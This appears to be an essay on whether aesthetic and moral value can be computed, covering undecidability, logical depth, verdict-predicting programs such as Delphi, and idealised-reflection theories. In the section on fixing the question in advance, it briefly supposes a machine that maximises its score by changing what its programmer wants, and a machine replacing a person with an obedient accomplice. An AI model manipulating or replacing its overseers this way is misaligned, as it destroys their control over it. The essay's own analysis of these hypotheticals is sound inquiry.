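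We can examine such cases using a machine that Turing described in 1939, which can consult an "oracle" for answers that no program can compute. Suppose our program has an oracle that reports whether any given computer will ever halt. The program then needs only one answer about the computer to print "good" or "bad", so the obstacle was descriptive. To show that value itself is undecidable, we would need a case in which the program still failed when given all the facts about what the computers and other physical processes would do.

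Borrowed undecidability also depends on the idealised assumptions of unlimited memory and time. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, so it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A larger computer could in principle find out which. If only the next thousand years matter, a program can simulate the will's computer over that period and see whether it halts. Both questions are therefore decidable, though answering them might be hopelessly slow in practice.

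We may not even need to know an act's outcome to judge whether it is right. Some philosophers think whether an act is right depends on the evidence available to the person acting. On this view, the villagers might be right to accept the money because they have good reason to expect the computer to run for centuries, even if it will in fact halt next year.

### Good actions as arbitrary programs

*How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (Baek, 2018) treats goodness itself as undecidable. Baek identifies goodness with free agency, and free agency with uncomputability. He defines a good action as "an arbitrary Turing machine" (an arbitrary program) and a bad action as a program that purports to solve the halting problem. His example of a bad action is racism, which treats a free person as predictable from a fixed stereotype.

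The paper then appeals to Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain kind of output behaviour and others do not, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. Baek concludes that no program can determine that a good action is good, although a program can determine that a bad action is bad.

The problem is that "arbitrary" describes how we choose a thing, not what kind of thing it is. A geometry teacher may prove a theorem about an arbitrary triangle, but there is no special class of arbitrary triangles. Likewise, any program could be the one we choose, even one that prints "7" and stops. If every program counts as arbitrary, then every action is good, and a program that always prints "good" classifies them all correctly. If only some programs count, Baek has to specify which ones before Rice's theorem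 can apply.

Baek's two conclusions, that badness is decidable and that goodness is not, also conflict if every action is either good or bad. In that case, we could take a program that decides which actions are bad and swap its answers to decide which are good. Baek presents the asymmetry between good and bad as another way of stating Gödel's theorem, but Gödel's asymmetry concerns what a program can list. A program can list the theorems of a system without being able to list the statements that are not theorems, whereas a program that can decide a set can also decide its complement. Both conclusions could be true if some actions were neither good nor bad, but that would need a separate argument.

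Many people think that we have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no reason to create someone just because they would be happy. Baek uses the model to explain this difference, arguing that we can predict harm but not benefit. However, Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. It doesn't prevent us from knowing what a particular program will do, or from making a good guess about how a particular child's life will go.

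One might also object that many benefits are predictable. Baek answers that saving a drowning child only prevents harm, and that a birthday present is a "shallow" benefit because somebody can give it at will. Baek says there is "of course" no algorithm for deep benefits, such as a parent's love. This classification makes deep benefits unpredictable by definition, so it gives critics no reason to stop thinking that loving parents predictably do their children good.

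### Value as computing time

Mondol (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value*, offers a precise quantity instead. It treats a creative work as a string of binary digits and measures the work's value by its logical depth, a concept that the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in the 1980s. Roughly, a string's depth is the time that a computer needs to produce it from a description that is as short as possible, or nearly so. In symbols, if K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, then

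depth of x = the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most K(x) + s digits long,

where s is a small allowance.

For example, an all-white picture is shallow because it has a very short program that finishes quickly. A picture of random noise is also shallow, because its shortest program has to include nearly every dot, and copying them out takes little time. A deep picture has a short program, but all its short programs take a long time to run. An intricate pattern that develops from a simple rule over billions of steps may be deep. Mondol thinks this fits the way people value things that took a lot of work, and it implies that valuable objects are rare.

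Depth is hard to determine because someone may find a short program that prints the picture quickly. A shorter program may run for years when we try it, and in general we can't tell whether it will eventually print the picture or run forever. No program can compute K(x) for every string, for a reason similar to why a list of incompressible strings runs out. This difficulty is also about what programs will do, so if depth were value, the undecidability would be descriptive.

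Many claims about depth are decidable but impractical to check. Suppose an artist claims that no program of up to 100 binary digits prints her picture within a trillion steps. A sceptic can test this by running every such program for a trillion steps. But there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ such programs, so even at a billion programs per second, the test would take about 80 trillion years. Mondol also describes a procedure that creates an object of depth at least T by searching for something that quick programs are unlikely to print. A machine can carry out this search, though it takes more than 2ᵀ steps.

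It is harder to tell whether depth has much to do with value. Mondol openly leaves out a work's cultural context and its audience. The paper mentions a story by the computer scientist Simon Colton in which a viewer values a picture of random dots more highly after learning that the dots represent the painter's friends. The dots have not changed, so their depth has not changed either. Mondol also says that because critics have identified Jackson Pollock's drip paintings as masterpieces, these paintings very probably come from short, slow programs. But the critics did not measure running times, so their verdict supports this conclusion only if we already accept that masterpieces are deep.

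Depth gives the wrong results even for a viewer who knows nothing of a work's history. Mondol notes that a string of zeros counts as deep if its length is a deep number, although such a string is not useful. A more general problem is that simple changes barely affect depth. Any program that prints a sonnet can be made to print it with the letters in reverse order by adding a short, fast instruction to reverse the output. The same instruction turns the reversed version back into the original. If we allow for the few digits this instruction adds to the program, the sonnet and its reversed version, which is gibberish, have almost the same depth.

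## Predicting people's judgments and judging what is good

There is no answer key for beauty or rightness, so an engineer has to train her program on people's verdicts. These programs often do well in tests, but the tests measure descriptive prediction, which means forecasting a fact that observation can settle. Here the fact is what certain people will say about a photograph or a promise.

### How to build a verdict predictor

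Suppose the photography society has kept 10,000 old entries. Five jurors vote "beautiful" or "not beautiful" on each, and the majority vote becomes the photograph's label. The engineer sets 1,000 photographs aside at random and fits a program to the other 9,000, in the same way as the program that reads digits. She then runs it on the 1,000 she set aside. If 950 outputs match the labels, the program's accuracy is 95 per cent. She needs the held-out photographs because a program with enough adjustable numbers could fit the other 9,000 by storing their labels, which would make it useless for new entries.

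The engineer could have followed the same steps with other labels. If the jurors had voted on whether each photograph would sell, she would have built a predictor of their opinions about sales. If they had tossed coins, the predictor's accuracy on the held-out photographs would have been about 50 per cent. A high score therefore shows that the votes follow a pattern, but not that the pattern is beauty.

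Luo and colleagues describe an early program, from 2004, that learned to tell professional photographers' pictures from those of home users. Its designers converted the output into a quality score and compared it with people's ratings, but a dull picture by a professional still had the label "professional". AVA, a large collection of images that people have rated, has been available since 2012, and by 2014 some researchers were training neural networks that learn which visual features to use. Researchers still have to choose whose ratings to predict. A group's average, one person's preferences and an expert's evaluation are different targets, and a program that predicts one well may predict another badly.

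In their survey, Luo and colleagues define "aesthetic measurement" as identifying aesthetic attributes, such as composition and depth of field, and predicting people's aesthetic evaluations. By this definition, a program can measure successfully even if the people whose ratings it predicts have poor taste. Birkhoff wanted his formula to measure the object, but his successors have mostly replaced his question with one they can answer using ratings.

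The survey takes its philosophical framework from Feng Peng, who argued in 2025 that beauty can be computable because people can recognise things they can't put into words. But he mainly restricts "beauty" to style or features, and temporarily sets aside its evaluative meaning. For instance, a program might learn to recognise the misty, half-empty landscapes of a certain school of painting. Restricting the term is a sensible way to begin a research programme. It also means his argument doesn't conflict with the claim that value is uncomputable, since that claim is about whether the landscapes are any good.

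Predicting ratings doesn't explain them either. One program in the survey forecasts the spread of people's ratings of an image, using a psychological model in which a person accumulates evidence until they decide. Luo and colleagues point out that accurate forecasts would not show that people decide this way, and that researchers would need independent evidence such as response times.

### Forecasting rain, forecasting verdicts and giving them

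Suppose one program predicts rain and another predicts what a panel will say about Ann's broken promise. Ann's sister, meanwhile, judges for herself whether Ann was right to stay with her father.

| | Weather forecast | Forecast of the panel's verdict | The sister's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What settles whether it is correct | whether it rains | what the panel says | whether Ann did right |
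| What counts as an error | "rain" on a dry day | "right" when the panel says "wrong" | "right" when Ann did wrong, even if everyone agrees with the sister |
| What happens if people change their minds | nothing, because opinions don't wet the ground | the old program starts to make errors | she may have a reason to think again, but she has not thereby become wrong |
| Whether stating it alters what it is about | no | it can, if the panel hears it before voting | no, though it can alter what people think of Ann |

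The third row matters most in practice. Suppose an engineer in 1829 had fitted a program to the Philadelphia reformers' verdicts on prisons, and the reformers later came to regard solitary confinement as cruel. The program would have become less accurate, so she would have collected new verdicts and fitted it again. She would have done the same if the reformers had learned nothing and were only following a fashion, but someone trying to judge prisons needs to know whether the reformers had learned something.

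Some people hold that "right" just means "what our community approves of". If they are correct, the second and third columns coincide, and a good enough forecast of the community's verdict is a correct moral judgment. But then the community can never be mistaken about what is right, so the reformers could not have discovered that their prison had been wrong all along. The view also implies that a juror on the panel who is unsure how to vote could settle the matter by forecasting her own vote, which she can't do because she hasn't yet decided what it will be.

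A program that matches a panel's verdicts also copies its mistakes. Suppose that each of 100 cases has a correct verdict, the panel gets 90 right, and a program agrees with the panel on 95.

| | Program matches the panel | Program differs from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Panel right (90 cases) | 86: program right | 4: program wrong |
| Panel wrong (10 cases) | 9: program wrong | 1: program right |

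The program is right in 87 cases, although its test score is 95. The engineer can count the cases in each column but not in each row, because she has only the panel's verdicts. With the same test score, the program could be right in as few as 85 cases, or in as many as 95 if all five of its differences from the panel correct the panel's mistakes. In that case, the test would count the corrections as errors, and training the program to match the panel every time would reduce the number of cases it gets right from 95 to 90.

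If "right" is open-ended, some cases belong in neither row. The panel will still vote on them, and the program will get the same credit for matching those votes as for matching the rest.

### Delphi

The best-known predictor of moral verdicts is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. According to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Delphi's training data contain 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, made by paid online workers, most of them educated white Americans. The researchers took these judgments from existing collections and used them to train a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already been trained on common-sense questions. Delphi outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

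On held-out examples, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI with no training on these labels, matched 79.5 per cent. Delphi's verdicts also change with context. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations by adding such details to simple acts. Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as people's, but it matched the size of the shift only 74.5 per cent of the time.

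Delphi reached 86.9 per cent with only a thousandth of the training examples. This gives some support to Jackson, Pettit and Smith's claim that everyday moral verdicts follow a learnable pattern, but the support is limited because somebody had already described each situation in a short phrase. Whoever wrote "spread fake news" had picked out what matters about the act, much as someone who described the girl to a program as "noisy" and "childish" would have picked out what the mother-in-law thought mattered about her.

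Some of Delphi's failures were bad forecasts of people's judgments. The researchers give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of the kind of query that Delphi gets wrong and people rarely do. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, asked Delphi about spending different sums on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi called $15 reasonable and accepted $15,000. It also accepted $15 million, which few of the crowdworkers would have done, and called only $15 billion wasteful.

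Other outputs were errors only when compared with a different panel's judgments. Delphi's output for eating with the left hand in India was "normal", though many people there consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues count this as a mistake, but "normal" might be the right output for a program that predicts what Americans will say about this.

The researchers also tested Delphi against a standard that did not come from a panel. They combined 213 descriptions of people, such as "homeless people", with 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and asked Delphi about all 8,094 resulting statements. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, and with about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. The researchers treated every disagreement as bias, on the assumption that everyone should have all these rights. That is a good moral premise, but they did not get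 it by counting crowdworkers' votes. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that they also held that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the disagreements from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent. Perhaps Delphi had treated some of the original statements as descriptions of a world in which many poor people cannot exercise their rights. The researchers then trained a second version, Delphi+, on extra judgments about queries that the public version had got wrong. On the statements as originally worded, this reduced disagreements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. Crowdworkers supplied the new labels, but the researchers chose the questions, partly to counter prejudice, so their own moral views helped shape the program.

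Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of what people judge, not a source of moral truth. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that they confuse the two, because a program that issues moral judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The objection is partly about wording. If Delphi printed "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong" instead of "it's wrong", it would clearly be predicting people's judgments rather than making its own. But the new wording might also influence people, since many care what most people think. The influence could be wide, since *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public sent Delphi more than four million queries. The website added a disclaimer within days of the launch.

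### A language model and a newspaper's ethicist

Researchers can also test a program by asking people to grade its moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. According to Scientific American, Dillion and colleagues concluded that language models have in some respects "achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

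Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the 50 dilemmas may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could have learned from Appiah's published answers. In their own study, they used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper printed after the release of an earlier model, GPT-4. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample of his style, so that raters would not just be choosing between writing styles.

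The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 experts from universities and the clergy. None of them knew who had written the advice. When they rated pieces of advice individually, they found the two sources about equally useful. When they chose between two answers to the same dilemma, they preferred GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The online group chose it 59.6 per cent of the time and the experts 55.5 per cent, but only 11 experts took part in this comparison and their preference could easily be due to chance.

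Taking care over style was sensible. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without telling them which was which. They rated GPT-4's higher. Undergraduates had written the human evaluations, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that the raters were responding to how the answers were written.

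Even with style held constant, these experiments measure how useful or moral advice seems to its readers. Patients can rate a doctor's letter as clear and thoughtful when the diagnosis is wrong, but a later scan may reveal the mistake. There is no comparable test for whether a reader of The Ethicist should have told her brother the truth. The ratings are evidence of the advice's quality only to the extent that the raters can recognise good advice. The experts' choices are therefore more informative than the online group's, but there were too few of them to settle much.

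### The same behaviour, different goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that people's behaviour alone can't reveal what they are aiming at. An engineer who wanted to correct a panel, and not just copy it, therefore couldn't separate its mistakes from its sound verdicts just by studying how its members behave.

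For example, every afternoon Ben walks past a plate of cake. He can take a slice or walk on, and he always takes a slice. Each of these descriptions fits what he does:

- Taking cake is worth 1 to him and walking on is worth 0, and he picks whatever is worth more.
- Taking cake is worth −1 to him and walking on is worth 0, and he picks whatever is worth less.
- Both are worth 0 to him, and he takes cake regardless of what anything is worth.
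- Taking cake is worth −1 to him and walking on is worth 0, and he picks whatever is worth more except when he can smell cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that leads from a person's values to his actions a "planner". They show that for any behaviour and any values, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the behaviour regardless of the values. Watching Ben for longer would not reveal his values, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. If Ben says he wishes he had walked on, that is also behaviour, which a planner can produce whatever his values are.

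Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't favour sensible descriptions over ones we would reject as silly, such as the second and third. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any combination of values and planner determines Ben's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The first three descriptions come close to this minimum, because it takes only a line or two of code to construct each of them from the behaviour. A realistic account of Ben would need more code to specify how strongly the smell affects him, and what difference it makes if he is tired or has company.

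Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic accounts of people are much longer than the shortest possible ones. They show that reversing both the values and the planner in any account gives another of nearly the same length. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since in a specially designed one a single symbol could stand for the realistic account.

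A friend who wants to help Ben should bring him more cake if the first description is right, but hide it if the last one is. To choose between the descriptions, she needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. She can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

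The result also applies to jurors. Suppose one of them votes against every photograph of a factory. She may have noticed that these photographs are ugly, or she may dislike factories so much that she overlooks the good ones. A program can predict her votes perfectly without distinguishing between these explanations, but the engineer has to choose one before deciding which votes were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that one can't infer what ought to be from what is without further premises. The comparison needs some care, because what Ben wants is itself a fact about Ben. A program with the right assumptions might discover it, and someone could still ask, as Sparks does, whether what Ben wants is good. The result shows that verdicts alone don't determine which of them are mistakes. Something else might, so the result doesn't show that value is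 undecidable.

### When the panel follows the forecast

Prewitt argues that predictors of value judgments could appear to improve rapidly without getting any better. Thinking about what is good takes effort, so as the forecasts become more accurate, people will be tempted to adopt them instead of deciding for themselves. Their judgments will then drift towards the forecasts, which will raise the measured accuracy further.

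Suppose a program matches the jurors in 80 cases out of 100. The jurors then start looking at its output before they vote, and they go along with it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. The program's score rises to 90, although its code hasn't changed. If the jurors come to trust it even more, the score may reach 100. Prewitt expects a sudden jump of this kind if people come to accept machines as authorities on value. If enough people keep thinking independently, he expects scores to level off at roughly human performance, and he would regard that as a success for the culture.

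He contrasts this with chess, where top players have improved partly by studying with programs. Their trust in the programs is justified because the rules settle who wins. A player who adopted a program's bad ideas would find out by losing games, whereas someone who adopts a program's bad ideas about beauty may never find out that they are bad.

Prewitt offers no data on how readily people defer, but several experiments are relevant. In the main part of their study, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups. Of those who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6 per cent said they would rather have advice from a human expert than from a program such as ChatGPT. Among those who also read both pieces of advice, 53.2 per cent preferred Appiah's when the sources were marked, and 46.3 per cent when they were not. People were therefore reluctant to take advice from a program before they had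 read any, but reading it removed much of that reluctance.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed came from a machine, whether or not a machine had made them. But in the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, people agreed more with the machine's answers than with human ones. They tended to assume that the answers they found acceptable were human. The experiment used models of the GPT-3.5 generation, now several years old. The results suggest that distrust of machines may not prevent the drift that Prewitt fears, because people can't act on that distrust when they fail to recognise a machine's answer. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that a program's advice can sway people even when the advice is inconsistent.

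In photography, the drift could happen without anyone reading a verdict. Luo and colleagues mention a Huawei phone that recommends how to compose a picture. If millions of people follow similar recommendations, their photographs will become more alike, and perhaps their ideas of a good photograph will too.

The society could test for Prewitt's effect by keeping a second panel that never sees the forecasts. If the program's score rose to 95 with the first panel and stayed at 80 with the second, the rise would be due to the forecasts' influence on the jurors. But this would not show that the influence was harmful, because the forecasts might have prompted some jurors, as a good critic does, to look again at pictures they had dismissed too quickly. Somebody would have to examine the pictures and decide whether the jurors' new verdicts were better.

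This is a problem for Prewitt as well. He says people can never be justified in trusting machines about value as chess players trust their programs, because there is no sure yardstick. But there is no sure yardstick for critics, teachers or friends either, and Prewitt thinks we rightly let other people influence our judgments, so the lack of a yardstick can't explain why we should treat machines differently. His other reason is that people, as members of a society, stand behind their values, and that handing such judgments to a machine abdicates responsibility. This may be a good reason for jurors to make up their own minds, but it doesn't show that the machine's outputs are less likely to be correct.

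### What a good forecast is worth

Some objections to verdict predictors apply equally to programs that predict ordinary facts. A program fitted to photographs from the last fifty years may fail on a new style, just as one fitted to fifty years of weather may fail as the climate warms. Forecasts of facts can also influence what they forecast. When a traffic service predicts a jam on the main road, drivers may take another route and prevent it. So neither objection shows that value differs from ordinary facts.

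Rain predictors and verdict predictors differ in what new data corrects. When the weather changes, new rain gauge readings correct the program's predictions about rain, which is what its users wanted to know about. New votes correct a verdict predictor's predictions about the voters, so they help users who wanted to know about beauty only if the voters are reasonably good judges of it.

If they are, a predictor can be very useful. Suppose that three jurors are each right about 80 per cent of photographs and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 51.2 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. A program that perfectly predicted the majority vote would be right about beauty more often than any single juror, even though the engineer had fitted it only to votes. Similarly, a person with no ear for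 music could make well-founded choices of concerts by learning to predict what the best critics will say, without judging the music himself.

The calculation assumes that jurors make mistakes independently. Extra jurors cancel out random errors, as extra scoring panels do, but not a prejudice they all share. Delphi's 1.7 million judgments are therefore less impressive, because most of the crowdworkers had similar backgrounds.

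Relying on experts might help, but the engineer would still have to decide which experts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics. A professional ethicist trained it by rating how strongly each possible response to a case engaged four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy, and then marking the right response. MedEthEx can't learn from two trainers who disagree, so it approximates the advice of one ethicist, and others might advise something else.

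The 80 per cent was also an assumption, because without an answer key nobody can count how often a juror is right. The society can still have reason to put more trust in jurors who look carefully, know how the photographs were made and have no friends in the competition, and it can check these things without first knowing which photographs are beautiful. If jurors chosen this way agree, their verdict is good evidence, and so is an accurate forecast of it. If they disagree, a program can predict which verdict will get more votes, but the society needs a further argument to show that the majority verdict is better.

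## Defining value as the result of idealised reflection

When its best jurors disagree, the photography society could define a beautiful photograph as one that suitable judges would admire after suitable reflection. Philosophers have defined goodness and rightness in similar ways. We can fix such a definition now without knowing its results, just as "the trillionth digit of pi" picks out one digit even for someone who has never worked it out. If the definition is correct, "beautiful" need not be open-ended, because even a new kind of photograph would already have a correct verdict, the one those judges would reach. Predicting actual verdicts would not be enough to apply the definition, since every living juror could be wrong about what suitable judges would admire.

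### Hume's true judges

Hume began his 1757 essay on taste with two common beliefs that seem to conflict. People say there is no arguing about taste, yet they think that anyone who ranks a feeble poet above Milton has made a mistake. *Aesthetic properties, mind-independence, and companions in guilt* (Evers, 2019) explains Hume's solution through his comparison with colour. A thing counts as red if it looks red in daylight to people with healthy eyes, and similarly, a work counts as beautiful if it pleases good judges. These judges have a taste delicate enough to notice fine differences, long practice in comparing works of the same kind, freedom from prejudice, and the good sense to understand what a work is for.

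Hume illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good but tastes slightly of leather, and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and a key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

Many later philosophers hold that beauty is the power to please such judges. On this view, a photograph in a locked drawer can be beautiful because it would please the judges if they saw it, just as sugar in a dry cupboard is soluble because it would dissolve in water. The inputs are the photograph and a description of the judges, and the procedure is a real or imagined trial in which the judges look at the photograph.

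Evers objects that people don't use "beautiful" as if it meant this. If they did, Ben would withdraw his praise of a photograph on learning that the experts dislike it, but neither ordinary people nor experts defer in this way. Ben could also look at a picture, find it unappealing and still sensibly judge it beautiful because of what the experts feel, and that seems bizarre. Evers grants that artistic merit is different. For example, the philosopher Noël Carroll reads Stephen King obsessively while judging him a bad writer.

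These objections are about what people mean by "beautiful", so they are weaker if beauty could be the power to please ideal judges without people knowing it, just as water is H2O even if people don't know it. Evers's point about disagreement is harder to avoid. Hume's description of the ideal judges doesn't guarantee that they will agree, and experienced critics do disagree, for example about whether the film *Boyhood* is a success. Evers suspects that such critics would keep their verdicts even if none of them had overlooked anything. If ideal judges can differ, there may be no joint verdict to serve as the standard. A defender can define beauty separately for each kind of sensibility, but then "beautiful" stands for several functions instead of one.

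### An observer and an adviser

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth gave a similar account of ethics. On his view, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines them all vividly, has no personal stake and no special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. For Ann's case, the inputs are all the facts about her promise, her father and her friend, and the procedure is to see how the observer reacts to them.

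Taken literally, Firth's observer would be impossible to simulate. Someone who knows every non-moral fact would know whether the villain's railway software is safe, but no program can determine this for every piece of software she might have written.

In Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. His example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus may want things for Lonnie that he wouldn't want for himself, such as a guidebook, which he is too well informed to need.

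### Fixing the question in advance

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) approached the same idea by asking what goal to give a powerful machine. He describes a machine with the goal "Do what I want". Suppose it scores 20 points if its programmer gets 20 of something he weakly wants, and 60 points if he gets 30 of something he strongly wants. If the thing he weakly wants is hard to obtain, the machine scores more by changing him so that he strongly wants iron atoms, and then supplying them.

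Yudkowsky compares this machine to a strange calculator. Given 2 + 3, an ordinary calculator works out the sum. The strange one works out "What does this calculator output for 2 + 3?", so whatever it displays is correct. On his view, people who ask what is right are like an ordinary calculator that can't print its own question. Their question is long and includes how to keep people from harm and how to give them more control over their lives, but it isn't "What will I end up wanting?"

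The philosopher Toby Ord tested this definition with the case of Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's, and nothing would change her mind after that. When Mary asks what is valuable, is she asking about her own pleasure or everyone's? Yudkowsky replied that her question includes both her present concern and her way of responding to arguments. On his view, working out the answer would lead to everyone's pleasure, but the starting point is fixed.

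Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had already proposed a version for humanity as a whole. A machine would start from the minds of the people now alive and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would act only where the results largely agreed.

Nick Bostrom calls such approaches "indirect normativity". Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea in a formula, in which the utility of a possible world w is

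U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to turn this into mathematics. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the first steps, which are to model one human brain mathematically and specify an environment for it. There, the simulated person has an enormously powerful computer, as long as he likes to think, and copies of himself to consult. At the end he outputs a score for the machine to maximise. A fixed program would in principle produce this score, but nobody could run it for long enough. The machine would therefore have to reason about what the output would be, as a mathematician can show that a huge number is even without writing it out.

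In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, not that it solved the problem of controlling AI. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that he had formalised only "the safe outsourcing of value extrapolation to a group of human uploads", and had not described how to extrapolate values at all. That is true, but it may be an advantage. A club can adopt the rule "the members' vote decides" without any theory of how members make up their minds. But Christiano's goal is only as good as the person it simulates, as the club's rule is only as good as its voters.

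### Can one adviser know every life?

Railton's adviser has to know what each of a person's possible lives would be like from the inside. In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that perhaps no single viewpoint could contain all this knowledge.

Suppose Clara could have entered a convent at eighteen and never wondered about the world outside, or become a war photographer. Not knowing about the alternatives is part of what the convent life is like. An adviser who remembers the war can't experience that innocence, but without those memories she can't compare the two lives. Sobel considered letting the adviser live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But the adviser would then remember the convent knowing everything she had learned elsewhere. After thousands of richer lives, she might see Clara's ordinary life as we would see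 life after a severe brain injury, and so wish Clara were dead.

Rosati added that people appreciate a life through their own character. A shy person and a bold one notice different things at the same party. An adviser with one temperament may miss what is good about some lives, and it is hard to imagine a person with every temperament at once. If the adviser has to change greatly to understand everything, it is unclear why Clara should care what such a stranger wants for her.

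A defender of this definition can require less than full information. Clara might have several advisers, each of whom understands a few lives well, or one who knows only the facts that would change her mind. Lonnie can learn that milk will make him ill without having lived other lives. But the advisers may disagree about large choices between ways of life. The objection also has less force against Hume, whose judges need practice only with works of a certain kind.

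### The same essays in a different order

The result of reflection may depend on the order in which a person encounters the arguments. Clara is comparing a staged photograph, which scores 9 for appearance and 2 for candour, with an unstaged one that scores 5 and 9. At first she gives the two qualities equal weight.

She then reads two essays. The one on honesty convinces anyone who gives candour a weight of at least 0.5, and raises that weight to 0.9. The one on form convinces anyone who gives candour a weight of at most 0.5, and lowers it to 0.1. Each essay leaves other readers' weights unchanged.

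| | Honesty first | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on candour at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one essay | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After both essays | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Staged photograph's total | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Unstaged photograph's total | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Final verdict | the unstaged one is better | the staged one is better |

Either way, Clara has read both essays and made no arithmetic mistakes. Her final weight stays the same however often she rereads them. Yudkowsky accepts that real people may be like this, and that hearing things in different orders could send them to "distinct attractors".

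Ord raised a related difficulty. A person may approve of changing from her present outlook to a second one, and once she holds the second, approve of changing to a third that her present self would reject. The overall change then does not seem to be progress, even though each step does.

In later notes, Christiano sketched a test that could detect such drift. After each short period, people would estimate how much of what they value was lost when they became who they now are, and the machine would multiply the fractions that remained. If it replaced somebody with an obedient accomplice, the score for that period would be close to zero, and so would the product. Small losses would also accumulate. If people lost a millionth of the remaining value every hour, half would be gone after about 79 years. But the test works only if people can recognise a loss that has just happened to them.

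Yudkowsky's main suggestion was to work through all the orders and check how far the results agree. Both versions of Clara would reject an accidental picture of the floor that scores 1 for appearance and 1 for candour, so that verdict doesn't depend on the order. For the staged and unstaged photographs, the program would print "not ranked", as the earlier program did when the accepted weights disagreed. This is a reasonable way to handle path dependence, but it means that reflection won't always produce a verdict. It also requires a list of the orders that count. The list should exclude any order that includes a blow to the head, and somebody has to decide whether to exclude orders that include an essay that persuades by flattery.

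### Which idealisation?

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that the facts alone don't determine which kind of reflection should have authority. Even full information may not be a neutral standard, because a being that had it would be very unlike us. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in patterns. The actual Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake, but can't explain why in terms the actual Joe could understand. This leaves open whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

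On the view Carlsmith examines, idealised reflection itself makes things valuable, so we can't check its results against an independent truth about value. Dorsey says that both critics and defenders of such theories have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. The difference matters here because information can correct mistakes about means, as it does for Lonnie, who already wanted to feel better and was wrong only about how. But someone torn between loyalty and honesty may know all the facts and still have to decide how much each matters.

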